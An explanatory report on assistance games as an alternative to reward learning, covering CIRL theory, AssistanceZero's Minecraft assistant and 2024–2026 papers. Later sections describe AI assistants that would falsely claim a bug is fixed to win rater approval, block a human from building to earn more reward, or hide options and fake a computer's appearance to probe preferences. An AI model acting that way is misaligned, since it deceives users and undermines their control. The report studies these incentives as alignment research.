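A reward learner has two modules. The first interacts with a person and produces a guess at her reward function, which may be a single function or a probability distribution over many. The second takes the guess and acts on it. Write D for everything the first module has learned from Ann, and b(θ | D) for the probability it then gives to each reward parameter θ. The second module looks for the plan that maximises

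Σ_θ b(θ | D) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ) ]

Nothing in this expression represents what Ann might say or do later. The planner treats D as all it will ever know about her.

An assistant has one policy, πᴿ, which chooses each action from the whole history of what the robot has seen, including Ann's behaviour. The best such policy maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

where the expectation covers both the possible values of θ and the ways Ann would behave under each. She is now part of the robot's environment. Asking her a question is an action with consequences that the robot can predict, like turning on the oven, and it is worth doing only if it leads to more reward later.

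Ann's policy πᴴ is a given here, as in Fern and colleagues' model, so the problem is an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, θ). The robot's action aᴿ moves the world to s′ with probability

P(s′ | s, θ, aᴿ) = Σ_{aᴴ} πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ)

and leaves θ unchanged. This does away with the tables of instructions that made CIRL games so large, because nobody has to decide what Ann should do for each possible θ. But somebody does have to supply πᴴ, which is the human model.

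### Reward learning as a restricted kind of assistance

Shah and colleagues conclude that reward learning is equivalent to what they call two-phase communicative assistance. This is an assistance problem with two restrictions:

- In the first phase, the robot can only communicate with Ann, for example by asking questions that she answers. Neither of them does any work.
- In the second phase, the robot works and there is no more communication.

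Once the second phase begins, the robot gets no further evidence about θ, so its belief doesn't change after Ann's last answer. It does best by maximising expected reward under that belief, which is what a reward learner's second module does. Conversely, any problem in which a machine questions a person and then acts on the answers becomes an assistance problem of this type if its questions are treated as robot actions and the person's answers as human actions.

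An optimal assistant therefore never does worse than an optimal reward learner with the same prior and human model. Without the restrictions, the robot can still ask all its questions before it starts work, but it can also choose other plans. The result has the same limits as the theorem that free information never hurts. It assumes that the human model is right, ignores the time and resources that computation takes, and doesn't show how much better the extra plans are.

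### Planning around an answer that has not arrived

Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, and a guess would probably be wrong. But the crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make the crust, wait for her to get home, ask which filling she wants and then add it. A reward learner can't follow this plan, because the question comes in the middle of the work.

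A simplified example, invented for this report, shows the plan's value. Ann is equally likely to want apple or cherry pie, and the robot can ask her only at step 3. Making dough takes two steps and adding the filling takes one. The right pie is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and the discount factor is 0.9 per step.

| Plan | What happens | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Make the dough, then ask | Dough at steps 1 and 2, question at 3, filling at 4 | 0.9⁴ = 0.656 |
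| Ask before doing any work | Question at step 3, dough at 4 and 5, filling at 6 | 0.9⁶ = 0.531 |
| Guess | Dough at steps 1 and 2, filling at 3 | ½ × 0.9³ = 0.365 |

The assistant chooses the first plan. A reward learner has to choose between the other two, so the most it can get is 0.531.

The advantage exists only because Ann is out. If she were home from the start, the robot could ask at step 1, make the dough at steps 2 and 3 and add the filling at step 4, for the same value of 0.656. The advantage also shrinks when delay matters less. Making the dough first is worth 23% more than asking first when the discount factor is 0.9, but only 2% more when it is 0.99. So the argument is strongest where a person is often unavailable, much of the work is the same whatever she wants, and delay greatly reduces the value of the result.

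### Asking only what matters

A reward learner's first module has to learn θ, which covers everything a person cares about. On TalkRL, Shah described a new household robot that sensibly asks its owner when she likes to eat dinner. It then asks what colour she would paint the house, and where she would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. All of these questions are relevant to her reward function. A person wouldn't ask the last one because the situation probably won't come up, but in a reward learner the planner makes that prediction, and the first module has no access to it. An assistant can put off the question until it has evidence that aliens are coming.

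The severity of this problem depends on how the reward learner picks its questions. Suppose it picks the question whose answer it expects to give the most information about θ. It is 80% sure that Ann eats at seven rather than eight, and it thinks she is equally likely to want her house painted blue or green. The paint question would give it 1 bit of information and the dinner question only 0.72, so it asks about paint first. Now suppose a mistake about either would lose 1 unit of reward, that it will cook tonight, and that there is a 1% chance she will ever have the house painted. The dinner answer is then worth 0.2 units of expected reward and the paint answer 0.005.

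Designers could correct the order of the questions without building an assistant, by telling the first module which tasks the robot is likely to have and letting it rank questions by their value to the planner. But the robot still couldn't put a question off. If a question is worth asking only when the answer is worth more than 0.1, the reward learner will never ask about paint, because it has to decide at the start, when the answer is worth 0.005. An assistant can wait until Ann hires a painter, when the answer is worth 0.5.

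De Peuter and Kaski (2022) took up this part of the argument. Their assistant advises a person but leaves the decisions to her, and they credit Shah and colleagues with the idea of reducing uncertainty where it matters for decisions.

### Learning from what people do in the kitchen

People also show what they want without answering questions. In another of Shah's examples, a robot starts by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which almost anyone would want. Meanwhile, a person begins collecting ingredients for a pie. The robot notices and gets out the mixing bowl and egg beater.

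A reward learner could learn the same preference, but more slowly. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Shah treats as a type of reward learning, assumes that the robot sees a demonstration of the whole task, usually given by a person operating the robot remotely. The robot would see one cake made from start to finish before helping with the next. An assistant can help with the first cake if it knows enough about kitchens and people's usual preferences to be confident that its help is welcome.

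An earlier experiment suggests that a machine can learn to do this. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), a principal and an assistant move around a grid of objects, and both receive +1 whenever either of them collects an object of the target class and −1 for any other object. The assistant has to work out the target from the principal. By the end of training, the assistant's own actions earned nearly all of the joint reward in each episode, so it must have been learning the task and completing it within the same episode. People in a kitchen would be harder to read than the principal, which was also a trained program and could readily adapt to the assistant.

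### Would it be enough to repeat reward learning?

Alternating between learning and acting does not solve the problem in the pie example. A robot could question Ann for ten steps, work for ten steps, and then question her again. Shah said that people often suggested this, so he and his co-authors named it interactive reward learning to show why it does not work. The two modules take turns but still don't communicate, so the planner never accounts for the answers Ann could give later.

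In the illustrative pie kitchen, however, it can work perfectly. Suppose the robot works for two steps and then asks its question. It plans as if it will have to guess, so it starts with the dough, which every pie needs. At step 3 it asks and learns that Ann wants cherry, and at step 4 it adds the right filling. That is worth 0.656, the same as the assistant's plan. The robot loses nothing because the best first steps are the same whether it plans to guess or expects an answer.

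This no longer works if the example changes slightly. Suppose the robot could also make a custard tart, which takes just as long and is worth 0.6 to Ann whichever fruit she prefers. The tart needs a different dough, and there is only enough flour for one batch.

- The planner that expects no more answers compares a guess, worth 0.365, with a tart at step 3, worth 0.6 × 0.9³, or 0.437. It makes tart dough.
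- At step 3, the robot stops to ask and learns that Ann wants cherry pie. It has no flour left, so it finishes the tart at step 4, which is worth 0.394.
- The assistant knows that it will be able to ask Ann at step 3. It makes pie dough and gets 0.656.

Both robots ask the same question at the same time. The repeated reward learner does worse than if it had not asked, because the question uses up a step and the answer comes too late to use.

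Repeating reward learning therefore recovers much of the gain from assistance when early steps are easy to undo or would have been the same anyway. It recovers little when the robot uses something up, breaks something or commits to a plan before it hears from the person. Designers could give the planner a forecast of when Ann will be available and what her answers would mean, but a planner that used it would already be solving an assistance problem.

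Shah's claim that the alternating scheme doesn't work is therefore too strong for simple kitchen tasks. It is more convincing for powerful machines, whose early actions may be hard to reverse. It also fits his 2019 warning that a machine that plans using its current estimate has a reason to stop learning.

Designers already repeat reward learning by hand. *Assistive Robust Reward Design*, a workshop talk by Dragan and He (2020), contrasted AI systems, which treat reward functions as fixed, with designers, who revise them as testing turns up problems. It proposed assisting the designer. A later version of the method predicts which environments would expose faults in the current reward function and shows them to the designer during development. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in unfamiliar environments more quickly than waiting for failures. The method keeps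 the reward function and the separate planner, but it plans for feedback the designer has yet to give.

### What assistance costs in computation

Shah was open about the paper's main limitation. He and his colleagues asked whether an agent that was optimal by their mathematics would do what people want, but not how anyone would build one.

The optimal assistant keeps a probability for every reward function Ann might have and updates all of them whenever she acts. Even if her preferences consisted of just 20 yes-or-no matters, there would be about a million combinations. The assistant also has to plan for answers it hasn't received. With ten possible questions at each step and two possible answers to each, planning five steps ahead involves 20⁵, or 3.2 million, branches. A reward learner that keeps a full distribution also has to track every combination, but it doesn't have to plan for future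 answers. In practice, reward learners often avoid both problems. Shah noted that many inverse reinforcement learning methods based on deep learning end up with a single estimate and no uncertainty.

The problem gets harder if Ann is still discovering what she likes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who chooses repeatedly among several options and learns the value of each by trying it, while a robot tries to help. Lawrence Chan, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper, describes the difficulty in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*. The robot's belief is a distribution over the human's own distribution over her reward, rather than over the reward itself. The standard methods for solving POMDPs scaled very badly, so Chan used deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network with a memory to act as the robot.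 He then ran a standard solver for hours to check that the network's policy was optimal in some of the environments. The "human" in that early version was one of five simple learning programs.

Chan's solution was sensible, but it still solved only tiny problems. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work on small assistance games allowed for about ten or fewer possible reward parameters, in simple grid worlds with unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons.

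In 2026, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues presented what they call the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In each round the human sees her current preference and acts, then the assistant sees only her action and responds. The algorithms aim for low "assistance regret", which is the gap between the reward the pair earn over all the rounds and what the best pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. Her preference may change between rounds, which the CIRL game does not allow. The paper also proves fundamental limits to learning optimal assistance in what it calls the adaptive setting. Because each side moves only once per round, a round cannot include a plan like the one in the pie example, where the robot prepares for an answer several steps away.

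### How far the assistant depends on its human model

Reward learning needs a model of the human too, but an assistant depends on its model for more decisions. The robot uses the model to decide both what to infer from Ann's behaviour and whether it is worth asking her anything.

Suppose the robot in the pie kitchen has made its dough and Ann has just come home. Counting from this point, asking her and then adding the right filling is worth 0.9², or 0.81. Adding the likelier filling straight away is worth 0.9p, where p is the robot's confidence in that filling. If p is below 90%, asking is worth more, so the robot asks.

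That morning, the robot twice saw Ann take apples out of the fridge. In its model, apple lovers do this 90% of the time and cherry lovers 20% of the time, so the robot is now 95% sure that she wants apple. It expects a value of 0.86 from adding apple at once, and it doesn't ask Ann, who is standing next to it. But if the apples are in front of the milk and everyone who opens the fridge has to move them, the robot has learned nothing about which pie she wants. Its pie is then right only half the time, which is worth 0.45. A robot that learned only from answers would have asked her.

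The model has to cover what Ann would have done in other circumstances as well as what she did. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that how the robot updates its belief in an assistance game depends on the entire human policy. Taking out apples is evidence for apple pie only to the extent that someone who wanted cherry would have behaved differently. An error about how people who want cherry behave can therefore mislead the robot about Ann even if she wants apple.

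A model can also be accurate about behaviour and still lead to conclusions that people would reject. Shah gave an example when discussing another of his papers, which assumes that people are noisily rational. A machine that applied this assumption to the world's food supply would see that Western countries go to great lengths to feed their own citizens and spend a small part of their budgets on feeding anyone else, and would infer that they care a little about hunger abroad. Shah thought this accurately reflected what those countries care about, judging by their actions, but was perhaps not what we want the machine to learn.

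It is hard for a robot to learn the right human model in training. Shah said the biggest obstacle is that nobody can put a person through a million episodes. Researchers often use simulated partners instead, and he had co-written a paper about the problems this causes. When both players receive the same reward, a program that trains with copies of itself only has to play well with those copies, and the training would not reveal that it plays badly with a human. In a competitive game, a program that trains against itself is constantly pushed to fix its weaknesses. Assistance games are cooperative, so a robot trained with copies of itself may learn a code that no person knows, like the one in the cooking game in which doing nothing meant "sandwich".

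Abbeel and Dragan, who both worked on the 2020 paper, also looked for ways to help without inferring goals. *AvE* (2020), which they wrote with others, notes that inferring a person's goal is difficult when there are many potential goals or when the candidates are hard to specify. Their robot instead tries to increase the person's ability to control her environment. For example, it might clear the counter and wash the bowls so that Ann can make whichever pie she likes. This requires a model of what Ann is able to do, but not of why she does it. However, a robot with this aim would not put a cherry pie in the oven before she came home.

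### Reward learning at the center in the same year

The center's researchers were still improving reward learning in 2020. Dragan co-wrote *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, which applies the noisily rational human model to many types of feedback by treating each as a choice from a set of options. The probability that a person picks option c is proportional to

exp(β · value of c under θ)

where β measures how reliably she picks the better option. A demonstration is a choice among all the paths she could have taken. A correction is a choice among all the ways she could have pushed the robot's arm, and switching the robot off is a choice between stopping it and letting it continue. With one formula for all of these, a robot can combine them as evidence about the same θ.

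A robot can learn from the type of feedback a person chooses. If Ann could have told the robot to slow down but grabs its arm instead, the robot can infer that she thought the matter was urgent. According to NeurIPS's summary of the reviews of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), the reviewers at first wondered whether the paper was more of a literature review than a contribution. They came to think that it made existing methods easier to compare, and that its model of how people choose between types of feedback was new and useful.

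Another example is the first of the seven NeurIPS papers that CHAI (2020) announced that October, a benchmark for imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning by Sam Toyer, Shah, Critch and Russell. The benchmark tests whether an agent still does what the demonstrator wanted in situations that differ systematically from the demonstration. So Shah and Russell argued for assistance in the same year that they made it easier to measure progress on one of the alternatives.

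Christiano had co-authored the best-known work of this type, the 2017 paper in which people compared short clips of an agent's behaviour. A comparison is a choice between two options. If the two clips have total rewards R₁ and R₂, the usual assumption is that a person prefers the first with probability

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

People therefore choose a clip whose reward is higher by 1 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 95% of the time. The fitting program looks for the reward function that makes people's actual choices as likely as possible. Chan recalls in his retrospective that by 2022 the default in AI had become to train a reward model on human preferences and then train a neural network against it. This method did not include a person acting alongside the machine or account for her uncertainty about her own preferences.

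Shah distinguished how people train a system from how the trained system behaves, and said his 2020 paper was about the second, so it was not an attack on this method. Suppose people compare clips of kitchen robots and consistently prefer the robot that makes the dough first and asks about the filling when Ann gets home. The method, which Christiano helped to develop, would then train a robot that behaves as an assistant. It could equally well train one that asks a fixed list of questions and then ignores her. The judges would need to see whole episodes, including the questions, because they couldn't credit the robot for asking if they saw only the finished pie.

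### A comparison of methods

Shah said he did not plan to do more research on the mathematics of assistance himself. Someone could look for algorithms that optimise the assistance objective directly, but he thought this would have less effect than other things he could do. He still believed that AI systems should reason as an assistant does, rather than first working out human values and then optimising for them, and he planned to keep arguing for this in projects at DeepMind.

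Earlier in the same interview, Shah had said that he spends most of his time on the chance that very capable AI systems will want to do things other than what humans want them to do. That is misalignment in Christiano's sense. Shah evidently saw no conflict between worrying about what a machine is trying to do and recommending assistance as the approach it should take.

The paper's arguments support Christiano, because nearly all of them concern competence. His human assistant has to decide whether to ask about the fruit, and if he decides badly, he has made a mistake but is no less aligned. A reward learner that keeps asking Ann about Martians and then bakes her pie two steps late may be trying just as hard to do what she wants as a robot that asks its one question at the right time. The mathematics also can't show that the assistant has the right motive, because it defines the assistant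 as a policy that maximises Ann's reward and compares it with a policy that pursues the same reward less efficiently.

The choice of method does affect intent alignment when Ann objects to something after the learning phase is over. A two-phase reward learner cannot take her objection into account, so it keeps baking the apple pie even as she says she wants cherry. It may have been trying to do what she wants when it asked its questions, but it is hard to describe it as still trying to do so. An assistant can treat her objection as evidence and change the filling, as Christiano would also expect a machine trying to help her to do.

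## AssistanceZero and whether assistance games fit systems built by deep learning

In 2022 Rohin Shah called assistance games "a pretty great framework" but said he didn't work on them because he expected human-level AI to come from scaling up deep learning and didn't see how the framework would make such a system safe. He had expected the same path to human-level AI when he reviewed Russell's book.

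### Shah's objection and the replies to it

Shah described training a neural network as a search through possible programs for one that performs well on the training inputs. Any intelligence is in the resulting program rather than the search. To get the safety that assistance games promise, this program would have to reason as an assistant does, keeping track of what people might want and narrowing the possibilities by watching them. But developers don't design this program. They only constrain its behaviour on the training inputs, and many programs behave identically on those.

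Suppose one kitchen robot asks Ann what she would like to drink because it is unsure what she wants. Another has learned to ask and then pour whatever she names. Both get perfect scores in training. If Ann, half asleep, asks for washing-up liquid, the first robot has a reason to doubt that she wants to drink it, and the second pours it. Shah thought that anyone who tried to guarantee getting the first kind of robot would rediscover the problems other alignment researchers already work on. He would have been excited about assistance games if general AI had looked likely to come from explicit planning or search algorithms.

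Shah also called assistance games "math poetry about what we want". He compared them to coherent extrapolated volition, which he called poetry in English. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Neither includes a method for building the AI. Algorithms for assistance games also rely on explicit probability distributions over enormous spaces of reward functions, and Shah expected general AI to arrive before good techniques for handling them.

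Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, was harsher, and his criticism did not depend on deep learning. He estimated that CIRL contributes less than 5% of the conceptual work needed to solve alignment, and probably less than 1%. In his view, specifying a learning rule that ends up at a good goal just restates the problem of specifying a good goal, and the uncertainty is "a red herring". He is right that most of the difficulty is in the learning rule, as the example of the robot that never saw Ann reach for the tea tin shows. But uncertainty does change how a machine behaves while it is still learning the goal, and it is the reason the drinks robot asks questions.

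Shah replied that someone who wanted to go to the Moon and discovered the rocket equation should be excited, even with 99% of the problem still ahead. Ngo thought the rocket equation contributed far more to solving its problem than CIRL does. Another participant listed concepts that seemed more useful than CIRL, including the distinction between an AI's intentions and its impact. Although Shah had done much to spread intent alignment, he ranked assistance games above everything on the list except the problem of inner optimisation.

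In his summary of Hadfield-Menell's 2021 interview, Shah wrote that assistance games were a good way to think about how large neural networks should behave once deployed. He was less sure what they implied for training, when there is usually no human in the loop. A 2023 essay claimed that researchers widely saw the agenda as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning, and cited Shah and Alex Turner. Shah denied holding this view. He said that assistance games address what an AI system should do and deep learning addresses how to make it do that, so deep learning can be used to solve assistance games. He had co-written a paper that did so.

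He also thought chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude had turned out "very assistance-flavored", which he counted as a successful prediction, though he doubted that the center's work on CIRL had much to do with it. He gave the center more credit for early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that grew out of Christiano's 2017 experiments with pairs of clips. He accepted the description "mildly against" further work on assistance games because he considered the second question more urgent. Turner told a reader who asked that he thought, with moderate confidence, that assistance games were mostly irrelevant.

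### Helping someone build a house

The center's most substantial answer came in 2025 with *AssistanceZero*, a paper by Russell, Dragan and others that shares its name with their algorithm. They tested the algorithm on a task based on the video game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person can see the design.

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. A player can move, place or break a block, or do nothing. There are more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any given moment. The reward parameter θ is the finished house. Both players gain 1 point when an action brings the grid one step closer to that house and lose 1 when it takes the grid one step further away. The house designs come from a collection, with some held back for testing. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals,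 whereas earlier assistance games had about ten.

The assistant cannot ask questions in words. It can wait and watch, or it can place a block and see whether the person leaves it there. It needs to know little about the design for some tasks, such as digging out the foundation once the person has outlined it, but much more to add decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a model of the human, which turns the game into an ordinary POMDP, and tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy towards actions that have earned reward, but it failed. An assistant that knows nothing about the design usually places the wrong block, so early training mostly teaches it to build nothing. The reward is also noisy, because it depends on the human's actions as well as the assistant's.

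Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the human from placing blocks and placing them itself.

### Searching with a guess about the goal

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search requires the result of each move and the reward it brings. An assistant has neither, because both depend on what the human wants. AssistanceZero's network therefore predicts four things from the history of the game so far: a promising action for the assistant, the total reward still to come, the human's next action, and the type of block that belongs at each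 location.

The search then simulates the game many times. At each step:

- It picks an assistant action, favouring ones that have done well in earlier simulations, ones the network recommends, and ones it has rarely tried.
- It draws a human action from the network's prediction.
- It works out the resulting grid and adds both actions to the history, giving a new history h′.
- It estimates the reward by averaging over what the design might be:

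R̂ = Σ_θ p(θ | h′) · R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

If the network assigns a 70% probability to a wooden block belonging in an empty spot, placing one there is worth 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. At 40%, it is worth −0.2, so waiting is better. The history h′ includes the human's simulated action, so the predicted design changes during the simulation as it would in a real game. The assistant can therefore plan for evidence it has not yet received, which the planner in a reward learner cannot do.

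The network gives ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 numbers, because storing a probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses would be impossible. During training, the program uses the true design and the human's actual moves to correct the predictions. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the predictions tended to drift towards the houses most recently used in training, so they added a penalty for moving too far from earlier predictions.

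### Choosing a model of the human

The assistant can only be as good as the simulated person it trains with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people. In half the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. Of the eight human models they compared, two maximise reward, three imitate the recordings, and three combine imitation with search. The prediction error below measures how badly a model predicts the moves of people building alone.

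| Human model | Prediction error | Share of house finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward maximiser (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search, all recordings | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward maximisers built much faster than people and predicted them badly, although the PPO version is a form of the noisily rational model used in much of the earlier theory. Pure imitation predicted single moves best, but it fell behind as its small errors accumulated. Imitation with search came close to people on both measures, and the assistants trained with it generally worked best with other simulated humans too.

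This is progress on the human model, the part of the approach that Shah had called extremely hard to get completely right, but in an easy case. The people in the recordings could see the design as a transparent overlay, so the researchers knew exactly what each person wanted and only had to learn how people try to achieve it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns the case in which nobody can check what the person wants.

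### What the assistant achieved

When the pure imitation model played the human, the new algorithm did far better than the best version of PPO. When the model that adds search played the human, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the algorithm with two assistants trained in a way that mimics how companies train AI products. The "pretrained" one learned to predict human building moves without seeing the design, much as a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's next line. The "fine-tuned" one then learned to copy the expert helper.

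| Simulated human | Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | Best PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero, no search when playing | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |
| Imitation with search | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation with search | Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
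| Imitation with search | Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation with search | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In the second comparison, the assistant saved the simulated human 27% of her building actions. The fine-tuned assistant saved under 2%, but it had only the nine sessions with the expert to copy, while AssistanceZero could practise on simulated humans without a fixed limit. The experiment also didn't include a full RLHF assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF usually compares single responses, and it is hard to say whether one step to the left is more helpful than one step up. So the experiment shows that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant at this scale, but not that this assistant beats one trained with RLHF.

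In the test with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. They rated the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, and after the person broke a single block, it removed the rest of the extra height itself, although nobody had programmed it to treat a broken block as evidence about the whole wall.

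### How much of Shah's objection remains

The Minecraft result addresses Shah's doubt about computation fairly well. The assistant handled an enormous number of possible goals by using a learned approximation, and people can inspect the network's prediction of which block belongs at each location. The approximation suits Minecraft because the reward for each block doesn't depend on the other blocks. Most preferences depend more on one another. Whether Ann wants the window open depends on whether the heating is on, and separate probabilities for the window and the heating would not capture that connection.

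The results do little to resolve his doubt about learned programs. Removing the search made no difference to the scores, so the network alone had learned to act like an assistant. It may work out what the person probably wants, or it may have learned many useful reactions to half-built houses, and the scores are consistent with both. The test houses were new, but they came from the same collection as the training houses, and none of the goals the assistant had practised on involved taking a house apart.

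Shah worried about what a trained system would do in situations unlike its training, especially a system powerful enough for this to be dangerous. He had never said that deep learning couldn't solve an assistance game, and results from a Minecraft helper can't settle whether his worry was justified.

### Would assistance remove the incentive to deceive?

Laidlaw and colleagues argue for replacing RLHF mainly because it can reward deception. RLHF rewards an assistant for responses that people rate highly, so the assistant can gain by fooling the raters. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person actually wants, so fooling that person doesn't increase it.

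For example, suppose a coding assistant fails to fix a bug. Raters approve of an honest report 60% of the time, and of a confident claim of success 80% of the time because some of them don't notice the bug. RLHF then favours the false claim. If the reward instead comes from tests that the user can't see, the bug lowers the reward by the same amount whatever the assistant says about it. Honesty may also raise the reward, since a user who knows about the bug can help fix it before the conversation ends.

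The paper outlines how to train a language model this way. The actions are chat messages, and θ is a task description drawn from a large collection. One language model plays a user with that task in mind, and another judges at the end whether the assistant completed it. Because the reward covers the whole conversation, the assistant has a reason to ask clarifying questions. For programming, hidden tests can replace the judge.

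This would probably remove some of the incentive to deceive, but only because the trainers have a better measure of success than the user's approval. In Minecraft the measure is perfect. A language model used as a judge can make mistakes, and an assistant could learn to fool it instead of the user. Laidlaw and colleagues claim only that there would be "less incentive for deception". Their proposal still requires trainers to specify the reward correctly during training, which is the problem assistance games were meant to avoid.

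### When a well-meaning assistant hides things

An assistant with a perfect measure of success may still not be open with the human it helps. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), by Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, again including Russell, examines whether an assistant that shares the human's goals would ever have reason to obstruct her view of the world. In the games it studies, the human and the assistant can each see things the other can't. These games are much harder to solve than CIRL games because they can't be reduced to a single planner's problem in the same way.

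They say that an action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the reward but give her strictly more information. One signal gives strictly more information than another if scrambling the first can produce the second, but scrambling the second cannot produce the first.

Sometimes the assistant has an incentive to reveal information. In one example, it tries to install software on a machine where error logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs it only when the installation worked, and the average outcome rises from 0 to 0.5. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which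 RLHF gave an assistant an incentive to hide error messages.

They found three situations in which the best assistant does interfere.

An assistant may hide information from a user to convey something it can't tell her directly. Suppose a user asks for a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with her other software. It deletes the incompatible versions so that whatever she picks will work. If she knows the assistant's policy, the shortened list also tells her which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair of policies involves no interference once the human takes the assistant's whole policy into account. They also prove that the assistant doesn't need to delete anything if it can explain itself freely, though in practice explanations take time and people misunderstand them.

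An assistant can have an incentive to mislead a user in order to learn her preferences. In one example, a user is choosing between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose for her between an ordinary machine and one with graphics processors. To learn which she prefers, it makes one of the two computers look like a graphics machine and observes which she picks. The incentive disappears if she can tell the assistant her preference or if she uses her choices to signal it.

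**The user makes mistakes.** One of two command options is better and is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, while the other is worth 0. From the full manual, the user learns which option is better and by how much. From a short summary, she learns only which is better, so she values it at the average, 4. Under the noisily rational model with β = 1, she picks the right option 98% of the time after reading the summary, for an average value of 3.93. After reading the manual, she picks it 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, for an average of 3.86. The assistant should therefore withhold the manual, since she does better on average with the summary.

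Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, though less certain ones. That is a generous description of the computer example, because a user who didn't know about the practice would believe something false. Christiano's definition leads to a more natural conclusion. Most people don't want an assistant to show them fake options, so an assistant trying to do what they want wouldn't do it unless they had agreed to it. An assistance game can represent this too, but only if the designer includes honesty in the reward.

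### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find a good policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (July 2026) presents algorithms that have such a guarantee for repeated games in which the human makes one move each round and then the assistant makes one.

Even in a game this simple, the number of possible policy pairs can be huge. With ten possible preferences and five actions on each side, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion. The paper makes the search manageable by using diminishing returns. The assistant's policy is like a menu that pairs each human action with a response, such as one knock for coffee and two for tea, and the human picks whichever item suits her that day. Adding an item never hurts, but it helps less when the menu is already long, and efficient methods exist for problems with this property.

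Those methods guarantee only 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward the best pair of policies would get. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. This limit would apply even if one planner controlled both players, so better communication can't remove it. It is a worst-case result, and many actual games may be much easier.

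Beyond that 63%, the total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall per round requires about 16 times as many rounds. If the players start with a shared code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the total shortfall grows only as √T, and halving the average requires four times as many rounds.

The guarantee requires the human to run her own half of the algorithm, changing her policy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The assistant also learns from the reward after each round, which the CIRL game does not allow.

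### Reading a signal in one round

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, also from July 2026, looks for games in which a robot can learn the goal from a single action. In its example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks, two of which are already in place. Shape A needs two more at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, then the robot places the last one.

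Suppose the robot thinks there is a probability b that she wants A, and she places her block at the side. If she were building alone, she would have to do this for A, but for B she could equally well have started with the top. The robot's new belief in A is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, this is only one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If she had placed hers on top, A would already have been impossible. Whenever b starts below one third, someone who wants A cannot get it, however rational the robot thinks she is.

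The paper's robot assumes instead that she is thinking about how a simpler robot would react. If she wanted B, she would do best to start with the top, because the simpler robot would then be certain to infer her goal. A block at the side must therefore mean that she wants A. When each goal has its own signal like this and signalling loses no reward, one round of such reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies. The time it takes is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions on each side.

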